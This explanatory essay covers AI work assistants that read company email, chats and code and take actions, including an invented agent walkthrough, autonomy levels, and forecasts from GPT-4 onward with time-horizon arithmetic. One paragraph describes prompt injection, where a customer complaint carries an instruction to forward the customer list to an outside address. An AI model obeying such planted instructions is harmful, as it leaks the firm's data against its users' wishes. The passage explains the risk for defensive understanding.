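# AI assistants that read company data and take actions: forecasts from the GPT-4 era and the evidence on reliability

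## What is an assistant that reads company data and acts on it?

An AI work assistant is a program built around a large language model. It reads a company's emails, chats, documents and code, and uses them to answer questions, write drafts or take actions such as sending a message. The language model reads and writes the text, while ordinary software handles the other steps, such as logging in to the mailbox, running searches and showing a person the button that sends a message.

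Many people came to expect such assistants after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 could read a complaint and write a decent answer, but it couldn't access the mailbox, and they forecast that models like it soon would. A recurring question since then is whether such assistants needed only better software, or better models too. A "GPT-4-class model" is about as capable as GPT-4 was when OpenAI first released it; the best models are now far more capable. "Unhobbling", a term from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, refers to the gains from giving a model tools, context and time to reason, rather than making it larger.

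### The working parts

A language model takes in text and puts out text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its programmers' guide *How tool use works* that the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, and never runs anything on its own. Other software, called the harness (or sometimes the scaffold), offers the tools, runs the calls and returns the results to the model as text.

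The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (June 2023) equated 16,000 tokens with about 20 pages, and the standard GPT-4 at the time could hold half that. The company context that an employee draws on (emails, chats, documents, support tickets, code, customer records) runs to many thousands of pages. So the harness uses retrieval, which means it searches a store of records and puts the results in the context window.

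Tool descriptions also take up space in the context window. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in a simulated office with an inbox, a calendar, a customer database and 26 tools for using them. Two of the models scored zero when given all 26 tools, because the descriptions alone did not fit in the window. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) uses a later version of the office and puts the tool descriptions and standing instructions at about 7,000 tokens, which the harness resends with every call.

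An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and receiving the result each time, until it stops. People also use the term more loosely. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition, even among the leading companies: OpenAI emphasizes the system's independence, while Anthropic emphasizes the model's control over its own process. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a broad definition that includes a plain question-answering system, provided that someone delegates the answering and checks the answers. The first, narrower definition is more useful for office work, where most of the danger lies in the actions.

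### From a complaint to a pull request

In an invented example, a small firm sells invoicing software. A customer writes to the support address that the October export left out several invoices and that the accountant has already filed the figures. The harness starts the agent whenever a message reaches that address.

| Step | New text in the context window | What the model emits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The firm's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the complaint | `search_emails`, with the customer's address and the word "export" |
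| 2 | Two older emails: the customer reported a similar gap in August, and an employee promised to look into it | `search_tickets`, with "export missing invoices" |
| 3 | An open ticket: exports drop the last day of the month | `search_code`, with "export end date" |
| 4 | A line of code that keeps only invoices dated before the month's last day | `edit_file`, changing "before" to "on or before" in a separate copy of the code, and adding a test with an invoice dated 31 October |
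| 5 | Confirmation of the edit | `run_tests` |
| 6 | Test results: all pass | `create_draft`, with a reply that apologises, explains the cause and offers a corrected export |
| 7 | Confirmation that the draft is in the mailbox | `open_pull_request`, with a title, a reason and the changed lines |
| 8 | Notice that an employee accepted the request | A short summary and no tool call, so the loop ends |

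At each step, the harness also sends the model the whole record of the steps above again. The model in this example has no other memory of the job.

A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, which someone may review before it is merged into the product. The firm in the example requires approval for the pull request, so the harness holds the call from step 7 until a person accepts, edits or rejects it. When a tool fails, the harness returns the error message and marks it as an error. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, if a request is missing a field, Claude usually corrects it and tries again two or three times before apologising to the user.

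The agent might address the reply to a different customer with a similar name, and the harness would send it. A wrong change that the agent makes to the world, like this one, is called a side effect. Styles and colleagues count any change to the office's records that differs from the expected one, so an agent that fails without changing anything has no side effects. The complaint might also contain an instruction to forward the customer list to an outside address. The model receives the firm's instructions and the stranger's email as text in the same window and may follow the wrong one, which is called prompt injection. OpenAI warned of it in the announcement that introduced tool calls to GPT-4, and advised developers to ask the user before sending any email.

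Xu and colleagues write the check on whether an agent did its job as a function, S = V(T, E₀, τ, E, O), of the task, the records before the work, the actions taken, the records afterwards and the outcome. The agent's closing summary is only one part of this evidence. The completion rate is the share of tasks that end in the required result, but the same rate can mean very different results over repeated attempts. If an agent succeeds with probability p, independently each time, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k succeed, pass^k, is p^k. At p = 0.9 and k = 5, pass@k is 99.999% and pass^k is 59%. Pass@k matters to a programmer who can throw away bad attempts, while pass^k matters to a firm whose agent writes to customers all week. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes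 with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

### ReAct and the typed calls that replaced it

The loop in the table goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper from shortly before GPT-4. Language models that reasoned step by step tended to produce made-up facts, and models that only issued actions could fail to reach the right conclusion from what they had found. *ReAct* combined the two approaches by widening the set of actions. If A is everything the agent can do in its environment and L is the set of all possible text, a ReAct agent chooses from A ∪ L. A choice from L, called a "thought", doesn't change the environment, but it is added to the context, so the agent can use it in its next choice.

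In Yao and colleagues' experiments on factual questions, the environment was Wikipedia, and A contained three actions: search for a page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. They did not change the model, Google's PaLM. For the harder question set, they put six worked examples in its prompt, each a series of thoughts, actions and observations (what Wikipedia returned), and the model continued in the same pattern.

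On a fact-checking test, ReAct reached 60.9% accuracy, against 58.9% for acting alone and 56.3% for reasoning alone. On questions that draw on several articles, it scored slightly below reasoning alone, 27.4% against 29.4%. The kind of failure changed more than the accuracy. In a hand-checked sample, invented facts or reasoning made up 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. ReAct failed through faulty reasoning, sometimes repeating the same step, and through searches that found nothing useful (23% of its failures). That looks like a good trade for office work, because an employee can spot an empty search in the record more easily than an invented invoice.

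ReAct has a practical weakness: the harness must find the action within prose. When Styles and colleagues ran GPT-4 this way, it had to write the keyword ACTION, followed by the tool's name and arguments in JSON, a common notation for structured data. Its most frequent error was leaving out the keyword, and then nothing happened. Repeating the task up to five times whenever the keyword was missing raised the completion rate from 43% to 49%.

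OpenAI had already released a replacement on 13 June 2023: versions of GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5 trained to produce typed tool calls. The developer describes each tool in advance, with the name and type of every field, and the model answers a suitable request with JSON that fits the description. In OpenAI's example, a request to email Anya about coffee next Friday becomes a call to `send_email` with two text fields, `to` and `body`. The new format kept the existing loop, and Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, wrote on the day of the release that the feature was effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern.

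When Styles and Miller returned to their simulated office in 2026 and gave every model typed calls, the format failures were gone. They credit constrained decoding, in which the software blocks any output that would break the required format, and more training on tool use. So one of GPT-4's largest faults as an office agent came partly from the software around the model, and partly from the model itself, since training on tool use changes the model.

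A tool call can be correctly formatted and still be wrong. When asked to forward some emails to a colleague, Fatima, GPT-4 addressed them to fatima@example.com. Styles and Miller attribute such errors to a sample address in the tool's documentation, which models imitated instead of looking up the real one.

### Five levels of autonomy

How much an assistant may do without a person is a separate matter from how well it does it. The complaint about the export could meet any of these arrangements:

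1. Answering. An employee asks whether other customers have reported the problem, and the agent finds the ticket.
2. Drafting. The agent writes a reply, which the employee can change and send, or ignore.
3. Proposing an action. The agent recommends a particular step, say a one-line change to the export code, and the employee carries it out.
4. Acting after approval. The agent prepares the complete tool call, and the harness runs it once someone accepts.
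5. Acting alone. The harness runs the call at once, and people learn of it afterwards, if they look.

A level of autonomy describes an action more than a product. The agent in the table searched mail and code on its own, left its reply as a draft, and opened the pull request after approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue more generally in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, since a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job.

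Feng and colleagues' own scale also has five levels, but it describes the user's role over a whole task, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, so it doesn't match the list above exactly. Their approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, and their observer can intervene only by switching it off. Someone who clicks "accept" on each outgoing email therefore ranks below approver on their scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this kind to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea equipment, and compares them to the levels of driving automation.

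Firms tend to start with assistants that provide information and later let them take actions. OpenAI (2025) described an assistant for its own sales staff that at first prepared meeting briefs and answered product questions. Once the staff trusted it, the company piloted having it update customer records after calls and draft follow-up messages that go out automatically.

### What could be built in 2023

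The first announcements came before typed calls. On 4 May 2023 Salesforce, which owns the workplace chat service Slack, announced Slack GPT (Salesforce, 2023). It was meant to summarise unread conversations and calls, adjust the tone of a message, and let employees without programming skills add AI steps to automated workflows. Anthropic's Claude app for Slack was available that day and OpenAI's ChatGPT app was in beta, but the workflow feature was due that summer, and Slack's own summaries and writing help were still in development. Most of these features belong to the first two levels.

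Coworker, a prototype from the start-up Humanloop, was more ambitious. It read each message in Slack, offered help where it could, and acted once someone approved. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates Coworker's code repository to 5 September 2023, less than three months after typed calls arrived, and lists GPT-4 among its topics. The last change in that listing is from June 2024, when the project had 31 stars. A small team could evidently build such an assistant, including the approval step, from what was on sale in 2023, but this doesn't show how often it would have done the right thing.

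### What companies sell now

Current products cover all the levels. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*, from 2025, introduced a feature that searches Slack, SharePoint, Google Drive, GitHub and other connected services. It mainly drafts text and answers questions, with citations to the documents it used. It can open only what the user already has permission to see. At launch it ran on a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained to look across several sources.

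Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) introduced Claude Cowork in January. The user gives Claude access to a folder, and Claude makes a plan, then reads, edits or creates documents there. It can also use outside services that the user has connected. It asks before taking significant actions, but it can delete files if someone tells it to.

A product now on sale closely matches the programming half of the invented case. Anthropic's *Claude Code and Slack* describes an employee tagging Claude under a bug report, after which Claude gathers the recent messages, picks the code repository and starts work. The employee then gets a summary and a button that opens the pull request, so there is about one click between a proposal and an action. In another Anthropic guide, Claude opens a draft pull request itself and links it back to the conversation.

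In April 2026 OpenAI added agents to ChatGPT that teams can share and use to write reports and code and respond to messages (*Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, 2026). ChatGPT Work followed on 9 July. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes it as an agent that acts across a user's apps and files and can work on a project for hours. It can also run on a schedule or when an event occurs, such as the arrival of an email. In one of OpenAI's examples, it uses new Slack and Microsoft Teams messages to update documents while the user is away, then shares the important changes with the team. Nobody reads the update before it is sent unless the user has asked to approve that step.

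## What did forecasters expect after GPT-4, and by when?

In March 2023, a week after GPT-4 came out, Bill Gates published one of the first forecasts of an assistant with access to a company's records. Later forecasts set deadlines ranging from mid-2025 to about 2035. The forecasters largely agreed about what such an assistant would do, but disagreed about what GPT-4 lacked, and above all about whether a model that has read the company's documents is as well prepared for the work as an employee who has been there for a month.

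### Gates's personal agent and company agent

In September 2022, Microsoft co-founder Gates watched OpenAI's model answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice biology questions correctly. In March 2023, his essay *The Age of AI has Begun* forecast two kinds of agent. A personal agent would see its user's latest emails, know about their meetings and read what they didn't want to bother with. It would also help with scheduling, messages and shopping on all their devices. A company-wide agent would have access to sales, support, finance and product schedules. Employees could consult it directly, and it would join every meeting to answer questions or speak up when it had something to add.

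Gates thought this was feasible because many tasks in sales, customer service and document handling, he wrote, "require decision-making but not the ability to learn continuously". Companies already train people for such work with examples of good and bad performance, and Gates expected the same examples to be used to train AIs. He named the cost of training and running the models as the obstacle.

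Gates gave no deadline for either agent, but the essay is about the next five to ten years, which means 2028 to 2033. Models at the time misjudged the context of requests and recommended hotels that didn't exist. He expected developers to have largely fixed such problems in less than two years, by March 2025.

Cost is a poor explanation for why good company agents were slow to arrive. Aschenbrenner (2024) noted in *Situational Awareness* that OpenAI's prices for GPT-4-level models had fallen sixfold for input and fourfold for output in about a year.

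Gates set a firmer date in November 2023, when he wrote in *AI is about to completely change how you use computers* that within five years people would tell their device what they wanted instead of choosing an app for each task. The agents he described would work across apps, make suggestions unasked and improve as they recorded their user's activities. He contrasted these agents with "bots" such as Clippy, Microsoft's old paper-clip assistant for Office, which work in one app, usually wait for a request and don't remember how someone used them last time. At work, an agent would help to write a business plan and create the presentation, and it would do some tasks independently if the user wanted. Gates also promised that the user would "always make the final decisions", which is hard to reconcile with independent work unless the user makes those decisions in advance.

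Gates listed more obstacles this time. Nobody had worked out how to store an agent's knowledge of its user, agents had no standard way to communicate with each other, and models still made things up. An agent that helps with work email would also have to know not to use personal information or a previous employer's proprietary data. Gates didn't estimate how long any of this would take, so his five-year forecast rests on his judgement alone. VentureBeat's *As Bill Gates invests in personal AI, says agents will be a 'shock wave'* pointed out that he already had a stake in personal AI that the essay did not mention.

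Gates wrote that anyone online "will be able to have" such an assistant, so a product that does the job would satisfy his forecast even if few people used it.

### Aschenbrenner's new hire

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner gave a step-by-step argument that the office agent was close, which Gates had not done. He compared GPT-4 to a smart new employee who arrived five minutes ago. It had the "raw smarts to do a decent chunk of many people's jobs", but it had not read the company's documents or Slack history, talked to the team or spent any time with the code. A new hire isn't very useful at that point but is quite useful a month later. On this view, much of what GPT-4 lacked was the context an employee picks up in that month.

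Aschenbrenner expected onboarding through context, longer reasoning and computer use to produce a "drop-in remote worker" by the end of 2027. This agent would join a company, go through the same onboarding as a person, message colleagues on Slack, use the company's software and make pull requests. Given a big project, it would independently complete the equivalent of several weeks' work.

Aschenbrenner suggested that a very long context window might let a company onboard a model as it would a person. Context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens for GPT-3 to 32,000 for the largest version of GPT-4 at its release and more than a million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. At GPT-4's launch, OpenAI equated 32,000 tokens with about 50 pages of text, so a million tokens is roughly 1,500 pages. That would easily cover a new employee's first month of reading but only a small part of most companies'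 mail and code, so the harness would still need retrieval.

Aschenbrenner's best evidence came from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. When Google put a dictionary and grammar materials for it in Gemini 1.5 Pro's context window, the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. This shows that a model can acquire a skill from its context alone. But Slack messages, unlike grammars, aren't written to teach, and many of them are out of date, contradict each other or assume knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as whom to ask before offering a particular customer a refund.

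A new hire also spends that month doing the job while other people correct the results. Aschenbrenner conceded in a footnote that people turn what they read into lasting skill through practice, and that language models had no equivalent. What a model learned in context did not pass into its weights, the internal numbers that training sets. Dwarkesh Patel made a similar point his main objection a year later.

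Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, so a week of work is 240,000 tokens and two months is about two million. He argued that letting a model use millions of tokens on one problem would make as much difference as giving a smart person a few months to work on it instead of a few minutes.

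The sums are right, but they measure the amount of thinking, not its quality. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making a fatal mistake that it never notices, it will finish a 100-step job correctly 37% of the time and a 500-step job less than 1% of the time. Extra tokens help only if the model uses some of them to find and fix its mistakes. Aschenbrenner recognised this, writing that models could take in long texts but got stuck or strayed from the task when they produced long ones. He thought a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's successful attempts, might teach it to plan and to correct itself.

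He supported the idea with a 2021 experiment on the board game Hex, in which about 16 times more computation during play could replace a tenfold increase in training. If language models behaved similarly, he reasoned, 10,000 times more computation during use might be worth 1,000 times more training, very roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. That is a big assumption, because a program that plays Hex can try out moves in advance and determine for certain who won, while an agent answering an angry customer can't send twenty replies and keep the one that worked.

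**Using a computer.** Aschenbrenner called computer use perhaps the most straightforward of the three. He expected that models that handle images as well as text would soon operate a computer as a person does, joining Zoom calls, sending email and reading shared documents. GPT-4 could already make typed tool calls by then, but only to tools a developer had supplied. An agent that can use a screen and mouse could work with almost any office program.

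Ten months later this was still difficult. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, reports that OpenAI's Operator agent scored 38% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. A typical skilled non-expert scores about 70%.

Aschenbrenner admitted that his error bars were large. He thought developers might run out of training data, or the gains might end with "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers". He also expected companies to be slow to adopt the models that came before a drop-in remote worker, because each would need new workflows and a lot of tedious integration. A drop-in remote worker would need much less, so its economic effect might arrive quite suddenly.

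### Is "unhobbling" a measurement?

A critique in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, listed Aschenbrenner's claim that GPT-4 was as smart as a bright high-school student as the first of his essay's "leaps of faith". He based the comparison largely on exam results. Exam questions usually define the problem and include the information needed to solve it. In office work, much of the job is often finding the relevant facts and working out what the person asking wants. Good exam results are therefore weak evidence that a model needs only a month of reading to become a useful colleague.

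Other critics replied that the gap between a chatbot and an agent is large, and that nobody had properly measured the "unhobbling" that was supposed to close it. Aschenbrenner himself called unhobbling the hardest kind of progress to quantify, and described his chart of its contribution as a rough illustration.

Aschenbrenner cited tests of GPT-4 on a set of agent tasks by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The base model, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, completed 5% of the tasks. The released version completed 20%, and better training, tools and scaffolding later raised this to nearly 40%. He also reported results on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, where GPT-4 solved about 2% unaided and 14–23% inside Devin, an early coding agent. He added that he didn't know how well Devin worked in practice.

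These gains are large, and I see no good reason to dismiss them. But they don't isolate the contribution of software, because the rise from 5% to 20% came from further training, which changes the model, and the rise to 40% came from both training and tools. An agent that fails at 60% of its tasks also can't yet do a colleague's job. The results don't show that the gains would continue, and Aschenbrenner thought the supply of unhobbling gains was probably finite.

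The word is also too easy to apply in hindsight. When a model fails at something and its better-trained successor succeeds, anyone can say that the ability was there all along and something was holding it back. That's plausible in some cases. For example, models did much better at mathematics when prompted to work step by step, with no new training. In other cases, training may have created the ability rather than released it, and we can't tell which from a higher score.

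A fairer test keeps the model fixed and changes only the harness. In a small test of this kind, Styles and colleagues let GPT-4 retry after formatting errors, and its completion rate rose by six percentage points. Aschenbrenner's argument holds only if such gains are many times larger.

### AI 2027's stumbling agents

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote its scenario as a story with checkable numbers in the footnotes. In the story, companies in mid-2025 advertise "personal assistants" that can order a burrito or open a spreadsheet and add up the month's expenses. The assistants ask before they buy anything, and few people use them. Coding agents do better. They take instructions through Slack or Microsoft Teams and make substantial code changes on their own, sometimes saving hours or even days. They are unreliable, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month, but many companies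 use them anyway.

In the footnotes, the agents of mid-2025 score 65% on OSWorld and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of SWE-bench problems. By early 2026 the OSWorld score reaches 80%, and the best public model resembles "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". In late 2026 the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, while people who can manage and check teams of AIs do very well.

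*Introducing AI 2027* predicted gradual improvement in 2025 and 2026, followed in 2027 by coding agents good enough to speed up AI research substantially. For the first two years, the forecasters mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project reviewed its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and put progress on the quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. It did not find especially heavy use of agents through Slack or Teams.

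Gates and Aschenbrenner had imagined one general assistant. AI 2027 separates the coder from the office helper. This makes technical sense because developers can train a coding model on tasks where automatic tests show whether the program works, but they have no equivalent test for whether a reply to a client was tactful. The scenario's fictional AI company therefore builds a curriculum to teach its model to use Slack. If models need such training to learn office skills, improving the software around an older model won't be enough to provide them.

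### The slower forecasts

Some industry forecasts were bolder than AI 2027. *A Reality Check on Agents* (Holmes, 2025) reported that executives at companies including OpenAI and Salesforce had declared 2025 "the year of agents". Later that year, truly autonomous agents had still not arrived, and technology leaders were telling companies to lower their expectations. *From OpenAI to Nvidia, researchers agree AI agents have a long way to go* (Goldman, 2025) described similar caution at a gathering in Berkeley that August, though several researchers there pointed to narrow successes in areas such as coding.

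Cal Newport, a Georgetown computer scientist who has written several books about office work, argued in 2024 that email would be hard to automate until AI systems could plan. Before answering a delicate message, a person imagines how the recipient might react to different replies and what would happen next. Newport thought language models, which produce their answers one word at a time, were badly suited to this simulation. He expected developers would have to combine them with components that could look ahead, but he did not say when this would happen.

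Newport and Aschenbrenner agreed that GPT-4 lacked planning, but Aschenbrenner thought a little extra training would supply it. Newport's argument applies to only some email tasks. In the invented complaint about missing invoices, the agent could look up a ticket, see the result and then decide what to do, without predicting anybody's reaction. Planning matters more when the agent sends an email, because it can't take the email back and try another.

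In a comment on Newport's later post, *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, a reader suggested that coding agents came first because coding problems have more structure than booking flights or negotiating prices. The reader added that coding agents also appeal to executives who hope to cut staff. This seems right to me as an explanation of the order in which agents arrive, but it doesn't explain how long the rest will take.

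Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and technology, challenged the new-hire comparison in June 2025. He had spent about a hundred hours building language-model tools for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips from his interviews. The models were passable at these tasks, but he complained that they didn't get better. An employee learns an editor's preferences over months of small corrections and notices their own mistakes, while a model starts each session with the same abilities as before.

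Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. When the student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next student, who has also never played. No student will learn to play from the instructions, however good they become.

This is the best objection to Aschenbrenner's argument, because it applies even if the model is clever and has read everything. The usual answer is that the harness can save each correction as a note and put it back into the context window next time. This works for many corrections, such as "Don't offer refunds on annual plans", because they fit in a sentence. An editor's sense of which story will interest readers is much harder to write down. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives learning to drive and learning a new job as examples of how much people learn from little experience, and asks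 whether the two are really the same skill. If they aren't, notes may be enough for some jobs and useless for others.

Gates said in 2023 that processing payments or insurance claims takes decisions but no continuous learning. If he was right, Patel's objection mostly doesn't apply to automating those jobs, though it is a much stronger argument against a "drop-in remote worker" that can do any job at a desk. A company could test whether an agent learns from corrections by giving it a hundred similar tasks in a row, correcting it after each, and checking whether it does the last ten better than the first ten.

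Patel also said he would take an even bet on an AI doing a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including finding receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices. His even-odds date for an AI that learns on the job as easily as a person, in any white-collar work, was 2032. Doing the taxes is a demanding office task, and his date for it is only about a year after Aschenbrenner's deadline.

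Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led computer vision for Tesla's self-driving cars, gave the slowest of these forecasts in an interview with Patel in October 2025. He expected a "decade of agents" instead of a year of them. By an agent he meant something like an employee or an intern, and he said people didn't yet hand such work to AI because the models lacked intelligence, couldn't use computers well enough and didn't remember what someone told them. A 2026 comparison of forecasts, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, likewise puts his timeline for human-level AI at about a decade.

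Karpathy drew on his experience with self-driving cars, where an impressive demonstration came years before a dependable product. In his account, each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. This is a reasonable warning about agents that act alone, but it applies less to drafts and proposals, because an office worker can reject a bad email before it does any harm, while a driver may have a fraction of a second to correct a car. His ten-year estimate rests on engineering experience, with no calculation behind it.

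### Better software or stronger models?

Each of these forecasts could come true in two ways. GPT-4 might already have reasoned well enough to be a useful office agent once it had better tools, retrieval and memory, or the job might need a model that reasons better. This matters when judging the forecasts, because a successful agent built on a 2026 model doesn't show that GPT-4 could have done the same work.

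Training makes it harder to separate stronger models from better software around them. Training a model of GPT-4's size to check its own work changes the model, though the software around it may stay the same. It makes sense to count the result as a stronger model, since GPT-4 as OpenAI released it could not do the same. By this standard, much of what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling counts as making the model stronger.

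He thought the remote worker would probably need "somewhat better base models than GPT-4", but possibly not much better ones. He also expected computing power and better algorithms to give the models of 2027 the equivalent of about 100,000 times GPT-4's training computation. If the remote worker arrives on time, it will probably run on a far stronger model than GPT-4, so his claim that a slightly better one might be enough will remain untested. In November 2023, Gates leaned towards the view that stronger models were needed, describing an assistant "far beyond today's technology".

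Several of the forecasts were vague, so the table words each one as a claim that someone could check.

| Forecast | Claim to check | Deadline | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, March 2023 | People can buy a personal agent that reads their email, knows about their meetings and helps with scheduling and messages on all their devices | 2028 to 2033 | Either |
| Gates, March 2023 | Companies can buy an agent that draws on sales, support and finance records, answers employees' questions and takes part in meetings | 2028 to 2033 | Either |
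| Gates, March 2023 | Models rarely misjudge the context of a request or invent facts in reply | March 2025 | Stronger models |
| Gates, November 2023 | Anyone online can ask one agent for a task that involves several apps, and the agent does it | November 2028 | Stronger models |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | After onboarding, an agent independently completes a project that would take an employee weeks | End of 2027 | Stronger models and better software |
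| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | A model only somewhat better than GPT-4 can do the same | No separate date | Mostly better software, with some further training |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | The best agents score 65% on OSWorld and 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | Stronger models |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Coding agents take instructions through Slack or Teams and make substantial code changes on their own | Mid-2025 | Either |
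| Newport, 2024 | No AI system handles an inbox alone until it can plan | None | Stronger models or added planning software |
| Patel, June 2025 | An agent does a small business's taxes from start to finish, including emails about missing invoices | 2028, at even odds | Stronger models |
| Patel, June 2025 | An agent learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | 2032, at even odds | Stronger models |
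| Karpathy, October 2025 | An agent can do the work of an employee or intern | About 2035 | Stronger models |

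## How is a trend in AI performance turned into a date?

Gates, Patel and Karpathy chose their dates by judgement. Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project extended a trend until it reached the level they thought an office agent would need. A forecaster who does this has to find a quantity that grows steadily, estimate how fast it grows and decide how much of it is enough, which is the hardest step.

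### Counting effective compute

Aschenbrenner tracked effective compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. A new algorithm that gives the same result with a tenth of the calculations counts as a tenfold increase in effective compute. He measured growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2.

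According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, training GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ calculations, GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. Some of that growth came from developers' one-off move from small experiments to whole data centres. Aschenbrenner therefore used the longer-run average of half an order of magnitude (about threefold) a year.

He attributed another half to better algorithms. The best evidence comes from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given accuracy fell at about that rate from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models up to 2023, but its estimate has wider error bars and leaves out the newest gains, which the leading companies no longer publish.

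Together these make one order of magnitude a year, or 10,000-fold growth in four years. Aschenbrenner's headline forecast was 100,000-fold. His ranges allow for the extra factor of ten, because by the end of 2027 he expected two or perhaps three orders of magnitude from hardware and one to three from algorithms. At one order of magnitude a year, the difference amounts to about a year of growth, which isn't much in a forecast like this.

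A shortage of training text was a bigger risk to the trend. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, while a large public copy of the web holds about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Aschenbrenner guessed that the companies would overcome the shortage by having models practise on problems and learn from their own attempts.

Aschenbrenner then added unhobbling, and tried to convert some of its gains into equivalent increases in compute. In one experiment, human raters liked a small model trained on human feedback as much as a model more than 100 times larger without that training. On mathematics, step-by-step reasoning was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in compute. In an Epoch AI survey, tools, scaffolding and similar techniques usually gave gains equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase. METR's results for GPT-4, which rose from 5% to nearly 40%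 on agent tasks, are harder to convert because one would need to know how much larger a model without unhobbling must be to score 40%. Aschenbrenner claimed only that the gains from unhobbling were roughly as large as those from compute and algorithms.

His table for reasoning time converts the tokens a model spends on a problem into human working time, at 100 tokens a minute.

| Tokens spent on one problem | Equivalent human working time | Orders of magnitude above GPT-4 |
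|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | 0 |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 |
| Hundreds of thousands | A working week | 3 |
| Millions | Several months | 4 |

Each row covers a tenfold range of token counts, so the times are approximate. At his rate, 10,000 tokens correspond to an hour and 40 minutes, and 90,000 to 15 hours.

This method does not link an amount of compute to the ability to do a job. Aschenbrenner made that link by comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and reasoning that another jump of the same size should produce something like an expert. The compute trend gives a reasonable date for the next 100,000-fold increase, but whether a model with that much compute can run a company's inbox is a guess, and calculating the trend more carefully does not improve that guess.

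### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. Fox describes the calculation in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Researchers record how long experts take to complete a range of tasks, estimate how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises, and then find the task length at which that chance is 50%.

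The curve is a logistic one, which can take this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, H is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If H is 12 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of three-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. These times are how long a person would take, and the agent may need far less.

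*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives examples of the tasks. The easiest are short factual questions about a programming language. Programmers take about eight hours to speed up a tool for testing stock trades, and about 30 hours to fix the control program of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement of its results, METR reported that the time a task takes a human strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. METR also observed that agents had more trouble stringing actions together than with any single action. It warned that the best models of early 2025 couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance, which is close to the job Gates had in mind.

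### From four minutes to a month of work

If a horizon doubles every D months, the wait until it grows from H₀ to H₁ is D × log₂(H₁ / H₀).

In March 2023, GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about four minutes, meaning it could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,000 minutes, which is 2,500 times longer and takes 11.3 doublings to reach. METR first estimated that the horizon doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would reach a working month after 79 months, in October 2029.

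Models then improved faster. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The rise from four minutes to 12 hours was 7.5 doublings in 35 months, an average of one every 4.7 months. At that pace, models would reach a time horizon of one working month in August 2027, more than two years sooner.

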